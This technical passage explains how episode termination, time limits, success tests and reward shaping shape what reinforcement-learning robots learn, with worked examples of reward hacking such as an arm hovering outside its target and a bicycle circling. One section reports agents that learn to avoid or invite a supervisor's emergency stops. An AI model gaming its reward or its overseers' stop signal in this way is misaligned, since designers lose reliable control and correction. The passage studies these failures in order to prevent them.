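More training doesn't help if quitting is the best policy, which is what the failure penalties in the robot systems described earlier guard against. The stopping condition suggests how large such a penalty has to be for an agent with no prospect of reaching the goal. A crash is an exit with a bonus of $-F$. With a reward of −1 per step and $\gamma = 0.99$, crashing is better than carrying on forever unless $F$ is more than 100.

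*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) trains a robot to respect safety limits by multiplying its reward by $1-\delta$ when it violates one, where $\delta$ acts as a probability that the episode has ended. This is meant to discourage violations, but it shrinks penalties as well as rewards. If the robot gets 0.2 for its task and a penalty of 0.6 for using too much power, its reward is −0.4. A violation with $\delta = 0.5$ raises that to −0.2. The researchers therefore allow no negative terms. They reward the robot for using little power, instead of applying the usual penalty for using a lot.

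If all rewards are non-negative, an agent never gains by ending an episode early. But it can then earn more reward by continuing, so if the task ends at a goal, the reward for reaching that goal has to be large enough to satisfy the stopping condition.

### Rewards learned from an expert's example

Researchers have studied these effects most closely in imitation learning, where the agent gets recordings of an expert instead of a reward written by a designer. In a popular method called GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning), a second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability $D$ that a state and action came from the expert. The agent's reward increases with $D$. Two common choices are $-\log(1-D)$, which is never negative and so can encourage the agent to prolong the episode, and $\log D$, which is never positive and so can encourage it to end the episode early.

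Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, illustrate the problem with three states: $s_1$, $s_2$ and a goal. The expert goes from $s_1$ to $s_2$ and then to the goal. A second policy goes from $s_1$ to $s_2$, back to $s_1$, to $s_2$ again and only then to the goal. The expert never steps back, so the reward for that step is close to zero. Let $r_{12}$ be the reward for moving from $s_1$ to $s_2$, and $r_{2g}$ the reward for moving to the goal. The expert's route has the higher return only if

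$$r_{12} < \frac{1-\gamma^2}{\gamma}\,r_{2g}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.99$, this means that $r_{12}$ has to be less than about 2% of $r_{2g}$, but with a fully trained discriminator it is 63%. Half of the expert's steps go from $s_1$ to $s_2$, and so do half of the looping policy's, so $D = 1/2$ there. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the looping policy's, so $D = 2/3$. With the reward $-\log(1-D)$, the paper gives 0.3 and 0.477, using base-10 logarithms. The base doesn't matter, because only the ratio counts. In natural logarithms, the loop returns 2.44 and the expert's own route 1.78. With these rewards, the expert's route earns more only when $\gamma$ is below about 0.73.

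Rewards can also lead an agent to put off finishing forever, which is worse than a single detour. Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020), in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*, consider an agent that copies the expert until the last step and then alternates forever between a wrong action, which gives 0, and a correct one, which gives $R$. This has a higher return than finishing whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.618. They call the preference for staying "survival bias" and the opposite preference, caused by rewards that are always negative, "termination bias".

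Kostrikov and colleagues fix this by no longer assuming that the absorbing state gives zero reward. They add a marker to the state that shows whether the episode has ended, and train the discriminator on absorbing states too. If the expert finishes and the agent doesn't, the discriminator classifies being finished as expert behaviour and gives it a high reward. That reward repeats forever, so even a small one has a large effect. At $\gamma = 0.99$, an absorbing-state reward of 0.1 makes finishing worth an extra 9.9.

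One experiment tested the effect of the bias alone on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot that has to hop forward without falling. The discriminator always output 0.5, so it had learned nothing from the expert and the reward was the same positive number on every step. The agent still scored around 1,000, about a third of the expert's score, and did better than an agent that had learned to copy the expert's actions directly. A good score in such a task is therefore weak evidence that the method has learned anything about what the expert wants.

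In two further tasks where speed matters, a simulated robot arm had to reach one of three blocks as quickly as possible or push one block next to another. The agent trained on recordings of people doing these tasks in virtual reality. With the always-positive reward and no special treatment of the ending, it failed completely despite having 600 recordings, while the full method learned quickly. However, the algorithm as listed in the paper also replaces the always-positive reward with $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which can be positive or negative, so the comparison may not show the effect of the absorbing state alone.

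### Small tests that expose the bias

*DERAIL* (Freire, Gleave and colleagues, 2020) turns the three-state example into a pair of diagnostic tasks. The agent can move back and forth between two states for up to 10 steps or leave for a terminal state. In EarlyTerm+ every reward is +1, so the agent should stay. In EarlyTerm− every reward is −1, so it should leave as soon as it can. An algorithm with no bias should learn both tasks from expert demonstrations of each.

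They ran three published implementations of GAIL, with 15 training runs on each task. Two of them matched the expert on EarlyTerm+ and did worse than random on EarlyTerm−. The third did the reverse. All three are supposed to implement the same algorithm, so a researcher who tested only one on a single task could easily mistake the bias for skill.

Freire and colleagues also tested a method that learns from preferences, which behaved like the expert in some runs and randomly in others. It compared equal-length segments of behaviour, and since every step in these tasks has the same reward, the comparisons contained no information. The learned reward remained at its random starting value, so whether the agent stayed or left depended on chance. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* warns about this undetermined constant in the reward.

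### Several ways to end an episode

Jena and colleagues object that a single learned reward for the absorbing state treats all endings alike. If most of the value comes from ending the episode, an agent that ends it the wrong way gets most of that value too. They tested this in five small grid worlds. In Empty and DoorKey, only reaching the goal ends the episode. In GoToDoor, opening any of four doors ends it, but only the red one counts as success. RedBlueDoors ends when the blue door opens, and the agent succeeds only if it opened the red door first. In DistShift, reaching either the goal or the lava ends the episode. The table gives the share of test episodes in which the agent succeeded.

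| Reward | Empty | DoorKey | GoToDoor | RedBlueDoors | DistShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always positive | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Always negative | 100% | 100% | 93% | 83% | 85% |
| Always negative, untrained discriminator | 100% | 25% | 38% | 0% | 65% |
| Learned absorbing-state reward | 100% | 83% | 26% | 70% | 76% |
| Either sign, $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | 100% | 100% | 97% | 91% | 97% |

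Agents with the always-positive reward almost never finished. An agent given a constant negative reward from an untrained discriminator solved Empty perfectly without help from the expert. In GoToDoor, it went to the nearest door, which is the red one a quarter of the time. The training curves show a success rate of 25%, and the 38% in the table comes from only 60 test episodes. Agents with the learned absorbing-state reward did about as well in GoToDoor as they would have by opening a door at random, which supports the objection.

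In the experiments, the always-negative reward did better than the theory suggests. Once the discriminator had learned from the expert, termination bias was mild, and the agent opened the correct door 93% of the time. The comparison with *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* also has weaknesses, because Jena and colleagues reimplemented that method with a different learning algorithm and averaged over only three training runs.

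Jena and colleagues prove that a reward that can take either sign removes both biases, but they assume a perfect discriminator that always gives $R$ for the expert's action and $-R$ for any other. Kostrikov and colleagues disagree that such a reward is enough. Early in training, the discriminator easily distinguishes the agent from the expert, so most of the agent's rewards are negative and it learns to end episodes early. The grid-world results don't resolve this objection, because the problem matters most when the agent is supposed to survive, and all five grid worlds are tasks to be finished.

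### How large should a survival bonus be?

For tasks such as walking, designers often deliberately add a survival bonus. In *Learning to Locomote*, Reda, Tao and van de Panne (2020) measured the effect of its size. They trained a simulated two-legged walker with a reward for moving forward and a penalty for effort, ending the episode if it fell. They ran the training 10 times with each survival bonus of 0, 1 and 5 per step, at $\gamma = 0.99$, and left the bonus out of the score when they tested the trained walkers.

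With a bonus of 0, the walker fell forward. With a bonus of 5, it balanced on the spot without taking a step. With the default bonus of 1, it walked and scored far higher than with either other value.

The stopping condition explains only part of this. At $\gamma = 0.99$, standing still forever is worth 500 with a bonus of 5. A walker that never falls does better, because it collects the same bonus plus the reward for moving. Judging by the scores Reda and colleagues report for the default version, moving adds roughly 1.5 per step. On that estimate, a walker with a bonus of 5 does better to stand still if it falls more often than about once in 330 steps. With a bonus of 1, it can fall as often as about once in 66 steps before standing still becomes better. A policy falls often early in training, and the larger the bonus, the more reliably it must walk before walking earns more than standing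 still. Reda and colleagues describe both falling forward and standing still as local optima, where training gets stuck although better policies exist.

The same thing happened in *Light-Loco-Parkour* (2026), which trains a legged robot to follow speed commands over obstacles such as stepping stones and balance beams. The main reward is highest when the robot moves at the commanded speed and is never negative, and a fall ends further reward. A policy trained from scratch on the hardest obstacles tended to stop in front of them, and with this reward alone it never crossed. A common solution is to reward the robot for reaching a position on the far side, but that wasn't possible here because this robot can't track its own position.

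## What the termination rule teaches the policy

In many walking tasks, a fall has no penalty of its own and lowers the agent's total reward only because no reward can follow it. Every ending affects learning this way, through the term for future reward in the learning update. How the software labels the last step can therefore matter as much as the reward.

### The update at the last step

After each step, a bootstrapping algorithm moves its estimate of $V(s_t)$ toward a target $y$:

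$$y = \begin{cases} r_t & \text{after a termination} \\ r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) & \text{otherwise, including after a truncation} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a walking robot gets +1 per step, $\gamma$ is 0.99, and the experimenter resets the simulator every 50 steps. A steady gait that never fails is worth 100. If the software labels the reset as a termination, only one step in 50 gets the wrong target, which may seem harmless. But the robot can't observe the clock, and its state in mid-stride looks the same on step 10 as on step 50. The learner has to fit one value to all of these steps, and it settles where

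$$V = 1 + 0.99 \times \tfrac{49}{50} \times V,$$

which gives about 33.6. This is the value it would have learned with correct labels and a discount factor of 0.97. With a limit of 1,000 steps, the same mistake gives 91, so longer episodes do less damage.

Now suppose the robot can also lunge forward, which gives +2 per step for 40 steps and ends in a fall. Lunging from the start is worth 66.2, less than the steady gait with correct labels. The wrong label doesn't change the value of lunging, because the robot falls before the time limit, but it lowers the estimate for the steady gait to about half that value, so the robot learns to lunge.

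Whether this counts as a mistake depends on the task. If the robot really has only 50 steps, it gets a total reward of 80 by lunging and 50 by walking steadily. The best plan is to walk for 10 steps and then lunge for 40, which gives 90, but the robot has to keep track of time to carry it out.

### Experiments with time limits

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) say that if a time limit is part of the task, the designer should treat it as a termination and add the remaining time to the state. If the limit is only there to give the agent varied experience, they say the algorithm should bootstrap from the last state.

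They compared these rules on a small grid with two goals, which gave rewards of 50 and 20. Each move had a penalty of 1, staying still had none, and an episode lasted at most 3 steps from a random cell. An agent that could see the time remaining went to the nearest goal if it had enough time and otherwise stayed still. An agent that bootstrapped at the limit learned to head for the goal with the reward of 50, even though many training episodes were too short to reach it. The standard agent, which could not see the time remaining and treated the limit as a termination, always went for the closest goal, even when it had too little time to get there.

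In their analysis, the standard agent bootstraps after only two moves in three, so its estimates shrink by about a third with each extra move. For a cell one move from the small goal and five from the large one, their formula puts the standard agent's estimate at about 7 for the trip to the large goal and 19 for the trip to the small one. Without the time limit, the longer trip is worth about 43.

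A clock also lets an agent adjust how much risk it takes. In another test, a car sits in a queue nine slots from its exit. Waiting moves it forward 50% of the time, while overtaking moves it forward 80% of the time but causes a crash 10% of the time. With exactly nine steps left, the car has a 0.2% chance of arriving if it always waits and a 13% chance if it always overtakes. With plenty of time, waiting is safer. The agent with a clock learned to switch between the two depending on the time left, which an agent without one can't do.

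Pardo and colleagues then trained agents on 19 simulated control tasks, with and without the remaining time in the state. At $\gamma = 0.99$, agents without the remaining time often did equally well at first and then stopped improving. As they got better, they survived to the time limit more often and so trained on more of the contradictory targets. At $\gamma = 1$, training without the remaining time often diverged.

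With a clock and a 300-step limit, the one-legged Hopper learned to throw itself forward just before the end, which the researchers call a "photo finish". It would have fallen if the simulation had continued. When they instead bootstrapped at the limit, a Hopper trained on 200-step episodes kept hopping for at least a million steps, or about two hours. In a third task, a ball had to push a cube to one target after another. Training episodes lasted 50 steps, usually enough for one target, and test episodes lasted 1,000. The agent that bootstrapped at the limit reached far more targets than the standard one.

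The wrong label also interferes with experience replay, in which an algorithm stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. As the agent changes, it runs out of time in different states, so the stored endings become misleading. Earlier work had found that a large store of past steps could badly slow learning in a grid maze. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result and found that the size of the store hardly mattered once they bootstrapped at the time limit.

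Reda and colleagues repeated the bootstrapping comparison with a different learning algorithm, using 10 training runs per setting. The gains were clearest for two simulated animals, Ant and HalfCheetah, which reach the time limit more often than the others. The limit was 1,000 steps and $\gamma$ was 0.99, so by the calculation above, values would be only about 9% too low. A uniform 9% error wouldn't change which action looks best, so the benefit probably comes from reducing errors that differ between states and making the targets less contradictory.

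Agents that can't observe how much time remains often still do fairly well. Pardo and colleagues suggest several reasons, including long time limits, low discount factors and observations that happen to reveal the time, such as the distance travelled.

In the racing example from Towers and colleagues, the agent can ignore a crash just past the finish line only because the episode terminates at the line. If the ending is a truncation instead, the agent learns to drive as though the race will continue, so it gives up some time on the last lap to take a safer path.

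### What counts as reaching the goal

To end an episode on success, the designer needs a test for success, and the agent learns whatever passes that test most cheaply.

The simplest test is whether the arm has touched the target once, and an arm can pass it by sweeping through the target. *SOLE-R1* (2026), which trains robots with rewards from a model that interprets video, scores its finished policies with a similar test. A run succeeds if the condition holds at any time step, so lifting an object briefly and dropping it counts. The robots never receive this score as a reward, but if a designer used the same test to end training episodes, the best policy might be to snatch at the object.

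A policy can also pass this test by luck. If an arm that moves at random has a 2% chance of being in the target on each step, and the steps are independent, it succeeds in 64% of 50-step episodes. A longer time limit raises the score without any change in the policy.

A designer can instead require the arm to be nearly at rest inside the target, which rewards braking and rules out sweeping through at full speed. But an arm that swings into the target and reverses direction is also at rest for a moment. If the simulator checks at that moment, the arm passes the test even if it can't stay in the target.

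Requiring the arm to stay in the target for several steps is stricter, but an arm can still pass the test without stopping. If the target is 4 cm across and the hold is 10 steps, it can drift straight through at 0.4 cm per step. The test also needs a counter in the state, because without one an arm on its first step in the target looks the same as an arm on its ninth, which is much closer to success. Parakh and colleagues avoid the counter in their reaching task by running every episode for a fixed time.

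#### Letting the agent decide when to stop

In indoor navigation tasks, such as finding a particular object in a house, researchers often give the agent a "done" action that ends the episode. The agent succeeds only if it is in the right place when it uses this action. It therefore has to recognise the goal as well as reach it, and it fails if it wanders past the object without noticing.

The stop action also lets the agent end the episode in one step from any state, so quitting incurs as little step penalty as possible. In the earlier example, with −1 per step and a bonus of 20 at a goal 30 steps away, the penalty for a false stop would have to exceed 9 to keep the agent from quitting on the first step. A success-only reward removes this incentive, but the agent may still do well by guessing if checking takes long enough.

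Two studies seem to conflict on whether the action should end training episodes. *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020) trained agents to imitate an expert on three tasks. The table gives the agents' success rates.

| Effect of the "done" action | Going to an object | Picking one up | Putting one next to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ends the episode | 99.7% | 99.2% | 99.6% |
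| Does not end the episode | 63.8% | 47.3% | 15.9% |

The researchers point out that ending early also fits more episodes into the same number of steps, so the agent sees more varied data. This may explain part of the difference. Another possible reason is that an expert who stops when the task is done leaves no example of what to do afterwards.

By contrast, *Structured Exploration Through Instruction Enhancement for Object Navigation* (2022) found that letting the agent use "done" several times per training episode greatly increased its success rate and learning speed. An agent that stops in the wrong place can then continue and find the object, so it gets more chances to learn what success looks like. But if false stops carry no penalty, the agent can use "done" at every step and only has to reach the target once to succeed. The full system therefore has a second component that filters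 out invalid stops.

The results are compatible because the imitating agent learns to match an expert who stops once, while the navigating agent mainly needs to find the object often enough to learn from it.

*FORGE* (2024) trains robots for assembly tasks. Its policy predicts whether it has already succeeded, and the system ends the run when this prediction exceeds a threshold. A low threshold can end the run before the part is in place, and a high one can make the robot wait after it has finished. In simulation, stopping after a fixed time led to longer waits than this method on every task for the same success rate, especially when the required success rate was high. A designer can also change the threshold after training, whereas a penalty for false stops is harder to change once the policy has learned from it.

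### If the policy keeps running after the goal

Suppose a designer trains the arm with episodes that end when it reaches the target, then leaves the policy running on a real robot. Nothing in training determines what the arm does after it reaches the target.

The policy is usually a neural network, which outputs torques even for states it was never trained on. Under the plain minimum-time formulation, every training episode ends when the fingertip crosses the edge of the target, so the agent never chooses an action from inside, and what the arm would do next does not affect the return. The torques the network produces there depend on how it generalises from states outside. The arm might slow down, or it might continue through the target at full speed. If it comes out the other side, it may be back in familiar states and turn around, and could end up swinging back and forth across the target.

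The value estimates inside the target are equally unreliable. Relabelling the goal as a truncation while still resetting the simulator there would not fix the problem, because the update would then use $V(s_{t+1})$, an estimate that no data has ever corrected. The arm can learn what to do after arriving only if at least some episodes continue past the goal, with a reward that distinguishes staying from leaving.

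Researchers usually end their tests where training episodes end, so there are few measurements of what happens afterwards. *Planning from Pixels using Inverse Dynamics Models* (2020) comes closest. It tests GLAMOR, a system that learns to plan short routes to a goal state, on a task with a pole balanced on a cart. The same trained model reached the goal most often when it could stop on arrival. It did less well when it had to plan to be at the goal on the last step, and worse still when it kept taking the shortest path to the goal for the whole episode.

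GLAMOR therefore lost some successes by continuing to run after it reached the goal. Our arm could lose more, because GLAMOR was still planning toward the goal at every step, while a policy trained only up to the edge of the target has learned nothing about staying there.

The Hopper's photo finish is a related case in which the episode ends at a time limit instead of a goal. Pardo and colleagues also trained agents on 300-step episodes and tested them in runs of up to a million steps. The agents that had treated the limit as a termination did much worse than those that had bootstrapped at the limit.

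On a real robot, the simplest solution is to stop using the policy once the task is done. The designer can switch to a separate controller that holds the arm still, but the robot then needs a reliable way to detect success outside the simulator. A prediction like the one in *FORGE* could do this.

### Ending the episode as a hidden penalty

The two update targets differ by $\gamma V(s_{t+1})$. Labelling an ending as a termination is therefore the same as labelling it as a truncation and adding a reward of

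$$-\gamma V(s_{t+1}).$$

If the agent expects a return of 50 from the next state and $\gamma$ is 0.99, termination acts as a penalty of 49.5. If it expects −50, termination acts as a bonus of 49.5. The designer doesn't specify this number, and it changes as the policy improves. A walking robot loses little return by falling when it has just learned to stay upright, but a great deal once it is skilled.

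Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026), in *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, found that this penalty can dominate training. They studied robots that learn from a supervisor's emergency stops, using a simulated expert as the supervisor. In one task, Lunar Lander, the agent must land a small spacecraft. It starts with an imperfect imitation of an expert's policy and receives a reward of −1 whenever the supervisor stops it and 0 otherwise. The training method also penalises moving away from the starting policy, so that the agent keeps its existing landing ability.

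They then removed the −1, so that a stop carried no explicit penalty. When they labelled each stop as a termination, the agent still learned to avoid stops and its success rate collapsed, although it should have stayed close to its starting policy.

Their solution is to end the run but label the stop as a truncation. The target changes from $-e$ to $-e + \gamma V(s_{t+1})$, where $e$ is 1 if the supervisor stopped the agent and 0 if not. With a next-state value of 50, the target is 48.5 after a stop and 49.5 after an ordinary step, so the stop lowers the target by 1, the penalty the designer chose. If the stop were labeled a termination, the target would be −1, which is 50.5 lower than after an ordinary step.

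The experiment doesn't show that labelling a stop as termination always makes agents avoid it. In the idealised version of the training objective, an agent that exactly follows its starting policy gets zero reward at every step, so it loses nothing when an episode ends. The practical algorithm also rewards varied actions and only approximates the starting policy, and one of these differences probably gave continuing a positive value. If that value had been negative, the same label would have encouraged the agent to get itself stopped.

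Even with the correct label, an agent can learn to avoid stops without learning the task. In another test, the supervisor stopped the lander only if it descended too fast near the ground. An agent trained only to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground and never landed. An agent trained to also stay close to its starting policy learned to land. These results all come from simulated supervisors, and a human might stop a lander that stayed in the air.

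### Violations that shorten the future

Termination is a crude way to discourage bad behaviour, because a tiny violation of a limit and a serious one both remove all future reward. Milosevic, Franz and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe a softer version. At each step, the environment reports the size of the violation, $c$, which is zero if the agent stays within its limits. The algorithm then calculates

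$$\alpha = e^{-\lambda c}$$

and multiplies both the reward and the discount factor by it:

$$\tilde r = \alpha r, \qquad \tilde\gamma = \alpha\gamma.$$

One can read $\alpha$ as the probability that the episode continues to count. With no violation, $\alpha$ is 1 and nothing changes. As the violation grows, $\alpha$ approaches 0 and the step acts more and more like a termination with no reward. The parameter $\lambda$ sets how quickly $\alpha$ falls as the violation grows.

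At $\lambda = 0.2$, a violation of 1 gives $\alpha = 0.82$. The table shows the effect at $\gamma = 0.99$ on an agent that gets +1 per step forever.

| Violations | Value |
|---|---|
| None | 100 |
| 1 on the first step, then none | 81.9 |
| 0.1 on every step | 33.1 |
| 1 on every step | 4.3 |

A single violation removes 18% of the reward the agent could have earned. The reductions from repeated violations multiply, so even small violations lose the agent a lot of reward if they never stop. Since the simulator keeps running after a violation, the agent can also learn to recover, which it can't do if every violation ends the episode.

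The method assumes that rewards are never negative because, as in the lunar robot's safety method, shrinking a penalty would reward the violation. Adding a positive constant to the reward at every step normally changes nothing if episodes never end, but here the agent receives the full constant only if it avoids violations, so the constant acts as a survival bonus. Milosevic and colleagues write the reward as 1 minus the agent's effort, so that the 1 encourages the agent to stay within the limits.

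The paper also distinguishes two versions of this partial ending. The difference matters because many algorithms penalise the policy for moving away from a reference policy. In the first version, both the reward and this penalty fade after a violation, as if the agent had partly entered an absorbing state. In the second, called virtual termination, only the reward fades.

Their main test trained a simulated human with 90 muscles to walk. Violations included walking at the wrong speed, pressing on the ground with more than 1.3 times body weight, and exceeding limits on joint torque. The researchers raised $\lambda$ from 0 to 0.2 over the first 5 million steps, then measured how much of the walking cycle stayed close to recordings of real people. Virtual termination reached 62.9% at its best, and an existing method that adjusts the effort penalty during training reached 64.6%, but this difference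 means little with only three training runs. Virtual termination reached its best result after 21 million steps, compared with 90 million for the existing method.

The method discourages violations but doesn't rule any out or guarantee a limit on their total. Suppose a policy has a 10% chance of an early violation of 20 and otherwise commits none. At $\lambda = 0.2$, its later rewards keep an average weight of 0.902. If the violation is 2,000 instead, the weight is 0.900. The average violation rises from 2 to 200, but the agent's return hardly changes because a violation of 20 already removes almost all the future reward in those runs.

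This limitation showed up in a standard set of safety tasks where each agent has a budget for its total violations. Both versions had far fewer violations than an unconstrained agent. But in a task where a car has to reach buttons, the version with the absorbing state either went over the budget or lost most of its reward, depending on $\lambda$.

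## How dense rewards pay for distance, speed and accuracy past the threshold

With a dense reward, how much an agent loses when an episode ends depends on the reward formula, especially on whether the reward keeps rising after the agent meets the success threshold. We call rewards that keep rising past the threshold margin-based.

The table compares five common formulas. The distance $d$ is in centimetres and the tolerance is 2 cm, as before. The forward speed row describes a runner with a finish line, because an arm reaching for a point has no forward direction.

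| Reward per step | Sign | Where it peaks | Past the threshold | If success ends the episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative distance, $-d$ | Zero or negative | At the centre | Rises from −2 at the edge to 0 at the centre | The arm has a reason to finish but none to centre itself |
| Closeness bonus, $e^{-d/10}$ | Positive | At the centre | Rises from 0.82 to 1 | Finishing costs the arm up to 1 per step, so it may hover outside |
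| Progress since the last step, $d_{t-1}-d_t$ | Positive when approaching, negative when retreating | At the highest speed of approach | Adds 2 in total between edge and centre | The arm loses at most those 2, without discounting |
| Forward speed, $v$ | Positive forwards, negative backwards | Nowhere, since faster always earns more | Continues unchanged after the finish line | The runner loses everything it would have earned beyond the line |
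| +1 inside the tolerance | Zero or positive | Anywhere inside | Stays at 1 for every step inside | The arm gets 1 once, as with a success-only reward |

The progress reward is less different from the distance reward than it looks. Without discounting, the distances in the middle cancel and the total is just the starting distance minus the final one. An arm that starts 22 cm away earns 20 for reaching the edge of the target, whether it takes 10 steps or 1,000. With discounting, the total over an endless episode is

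$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}(d_{t-1}-d_t) = d_0-(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty}\gamma^{t-1}d_t.$$

The right-hand side is a constant minus a small multiple of the discounted distance. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the progress reward therefore ranks policies exactly as the distance reward does, but at a hundredth of the scale. It too favours the centre of the target over the edge.

### Raw speed and commanded speed

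Suppose a simulated runner receives its forward speed in metres per second as its reward on every step. There are ten steps per second, and the finish line is 100 metres away. At 5 m/s the runner needs 200 steps and collects 1,000. At 10 m/s it needs 100 steps and also collects 1,000. If the episode ends at the line and $\gamma = 1$, the runner gains nothing by going faster, even though its reward is its speed. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the faster run is worth 634 and the slower one 433. If the episode instead always lasts 200 steps, the faster run collects 2,000 before discounting, half of it after the line.

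In Safety-Gymnasium's *Circle*, a simulated task in which an agent has to travel around a circle, there is no finish line at all, only a limit of 500 steps. The reward is

$$R = \frac{v_{\text{around}}}{1+|r-r_c|},$$

where $v_{\text{around}}$ is the agent's speed around the centre, $r$ is its distance from the centre and $r_c$ is the radius of the circle. On the line, a speed of 1 earns 1 and a speed of 2 earns 2. An agent that travels at speed 2 half a unit off the line earns 1.33, which is more than it would earn by following the line exactly at speed 1. So the agent can make up for poor accuracy with speed, and there is no speed at which it has done enough.

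Designers of walking robots more often want a particular speed. A typical velocity-tracking reward is

$$r = \exp\left(-\frac{(v-v^*)^2}{\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $v^*$ is the commanded speed and $\sigma$ sets how much error the designer tolerates. With a command of 1 m/s and $\sigma = 0.5$ m/s, the robot gets 1 at exactly 1 m/s, 0.37 at either 0.5 or 1.5 m/s, and only 0.02 at 2 m/s. The main reward in *Light-Loco-Parkour* has a peak of this kind. Brodeur, in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and self driving cars*, likewise builds a reward for video-game cars around a path and a target speed. Such terms are often only a small part of the whole: one reward function that he saw at the games company Ubisoft took almost 400 lines of code. The simulated cheetah from the *DeepMind Control Suite*, whose reward levels off at 10 m/s, is an intermediate case.

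A tracking reward stops rising with speed but keeps adding up over time. If the designer added a finish line that ended the episode, the robot could collect more reward by staying away from it.

### Hovering just outside the target

The closeness bonus creates this problem for the arm. Suppose the episode ends when the fingertip comes within 2 cm of the target, and the arm gets a completion bonus of 10. An arm that waits 2.1 cm away gets $e^{-0.21} = 0.81$ per step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, waiting there forever is worth 81, while finishing is worth 10. By the stopping condition, the arm would finish only if the bonus exceeded 81, or 811 at $\gamma = 0.999$.

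After waiting 14 steps, the arm has collected more reward than the bonus provides. Its training reward curve would look excellent, although its success rate is zero.

The best hovering distance depends on how steady the arm is. If it has a 1% chance per step of slipping into the target from 2.1 cm, hovering there is worth about 45. If it can hover at 5 cm without slipping, it earns 0.61 per step, which is worth 61. A shaky arm therefore does better by backing away from the target, even though the designer wrote the reward to bring it closer.

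The designer could let the episode continue after success. The arm would then enter and move to the centre, where it receives the full reward of 1 per step. Or the designer could subtract 1 from the closeness bonus, so that waiting at 2.1 cm gives a reward of -0.19 per step. That encourages the arm to finish, but also to crash if a crash ends the episode. The designer could also reward changes in closeness instead of closeness itself, which works only if moving away loses as much reward as moving closer gains.

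### The bicycle that rode in circles

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, recount that when the agent was rewarded for moving toward the goal, it rode in circles, collecting the reward repeatedly without ever arriving. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, explains that such failures occur because an agent can gain more reward by returning many times to an area that gives a reward if there is no penalty for leaving it.

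The arm can exploit the same gap. Suppose it gets a reward of 1 for every centimetre it moves toward the target and nothing for moving away. From 1 cm outside the target, it can move 1 cm back and 1 cm forward indefinitely, earning 1 every other step, for a discounted return of about 50 at $\gamma = 0.99$. The completion bonus would have to exceed about 49 for entering the target to earn more. If the arm instead gets −1 for every centimetre it moves away, the rewards for the two moves cancel, apart from a small remainder due to discounting.

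Forbes and colleagues list other cases, including a soccer robot that was rewarded for touching the ball and learned to stand next to it and vibrate. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes a racing-game agent that also went round in circles. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) says some well-known bugs of this sort arise because the extra reward isn't a difference in potential between states.

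### Potential-based shaping

Potential-based shaping, which came up earlier as a safe way to add a constant, can also guide an agent toward a goal. The designer chooses a potential $\Phi$ that is higher in states nearer the goal, and each step from a state $s$ to the next state $s'$ adds

$$F = \gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the designer's reward. Over an episode of $N$ steps, the discounted extra reward is

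$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1)-\Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2)-\Phi(s_1)] + \dots + \gamma^{N-1}[\gamma\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_{N-1})].$$

The term $\gamma\Phi(s_1)$ appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and so does every later term except the last. The sum therefore collapses, or telescopes, to

$$\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)-\Phi(s_0).$$

The agent can't change $\Phi(s_0)$, because it doesn't choose where it starts. If the episode never ends, $\gamma$ is below 1 and the potential is bounded, the other term shrinks to zero. Every path from the same start then gets the same total extra reward, so a bicycle that circles forever gets no more of it than one that rides straight to the goal. The factor $\gamma$ in the formula removes the small remainder in the arm's loop.

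*Calculus on MDPs* (Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave, 2022) compares this to a conservative force in physics, such as gravity, where the energy needed for a journey depends only on its start and end. With discounting, the length of the journey also matters.

Ng and colleagues also proved that any extra reward other than potential-based shaping can change the best policy in some environment, so a designer who knows nothing about the environment has no other safe choice. Jenner and colleagues showed that potential-based shaping remains the only safe choice even if the designer knows which moves are possible, as long as the agent might be able to control which of them happens.

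For the hovering arm, we can use $e^{-d/10}$ as a potential instead of a reward, with a potential of 0 once the episode has ended. Waiting at 2.1 cm then gives $(0.99-1)\times 0.81 = -0.0081$ per step, or −0.81 in total if the arm waits forever. Entering gives the bonus of 10 minus the same 0.81. The difference is exactly 10, as it would be without shaping, so the arm should enter.

### The term left over at the end of an episode

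That calculation assumed that the potential is zero after the episode ends. Otherwise, an episode that ends after $N$ steps leaves the term $\gamma^N\Phi(s_N)$, which can change which policy is best because the agent's choices affect both $N$ and the final state.

Grześ gives an example with two terminal states, each one step from the start. Entering the first gives a reward of 0 and entering the second gives 100, so the agent should choose the second. But the designer has assigned a potential of 1,000 to the first, 10 to the second and 0 to the start. The agent now gets $1000\gamma$ for entering the first and $100+10\gamma$ for entering the second. At $\gamma = 0.99$ these are 990 and 109.9, so the agent prefers the wrong state. The same happens whenever $\gamma$ is above 10/99, or about 0.1.

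In earlier work, Grześ had proposed giving no shaping reward on the last step, but the sum then ends one step sooner and still leaves $\gamma^{N-1}\Phi(s_{N-1})$. His correction is the zero potential mentioned earlier, $\Phi(s_N) = 0$, for whatever state ends the episode. The shaping reward on the last step is then $-\Phi(s_{N-1})$, which cancels what the agent gained by reaching a state with high potential. The same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it without ending there.

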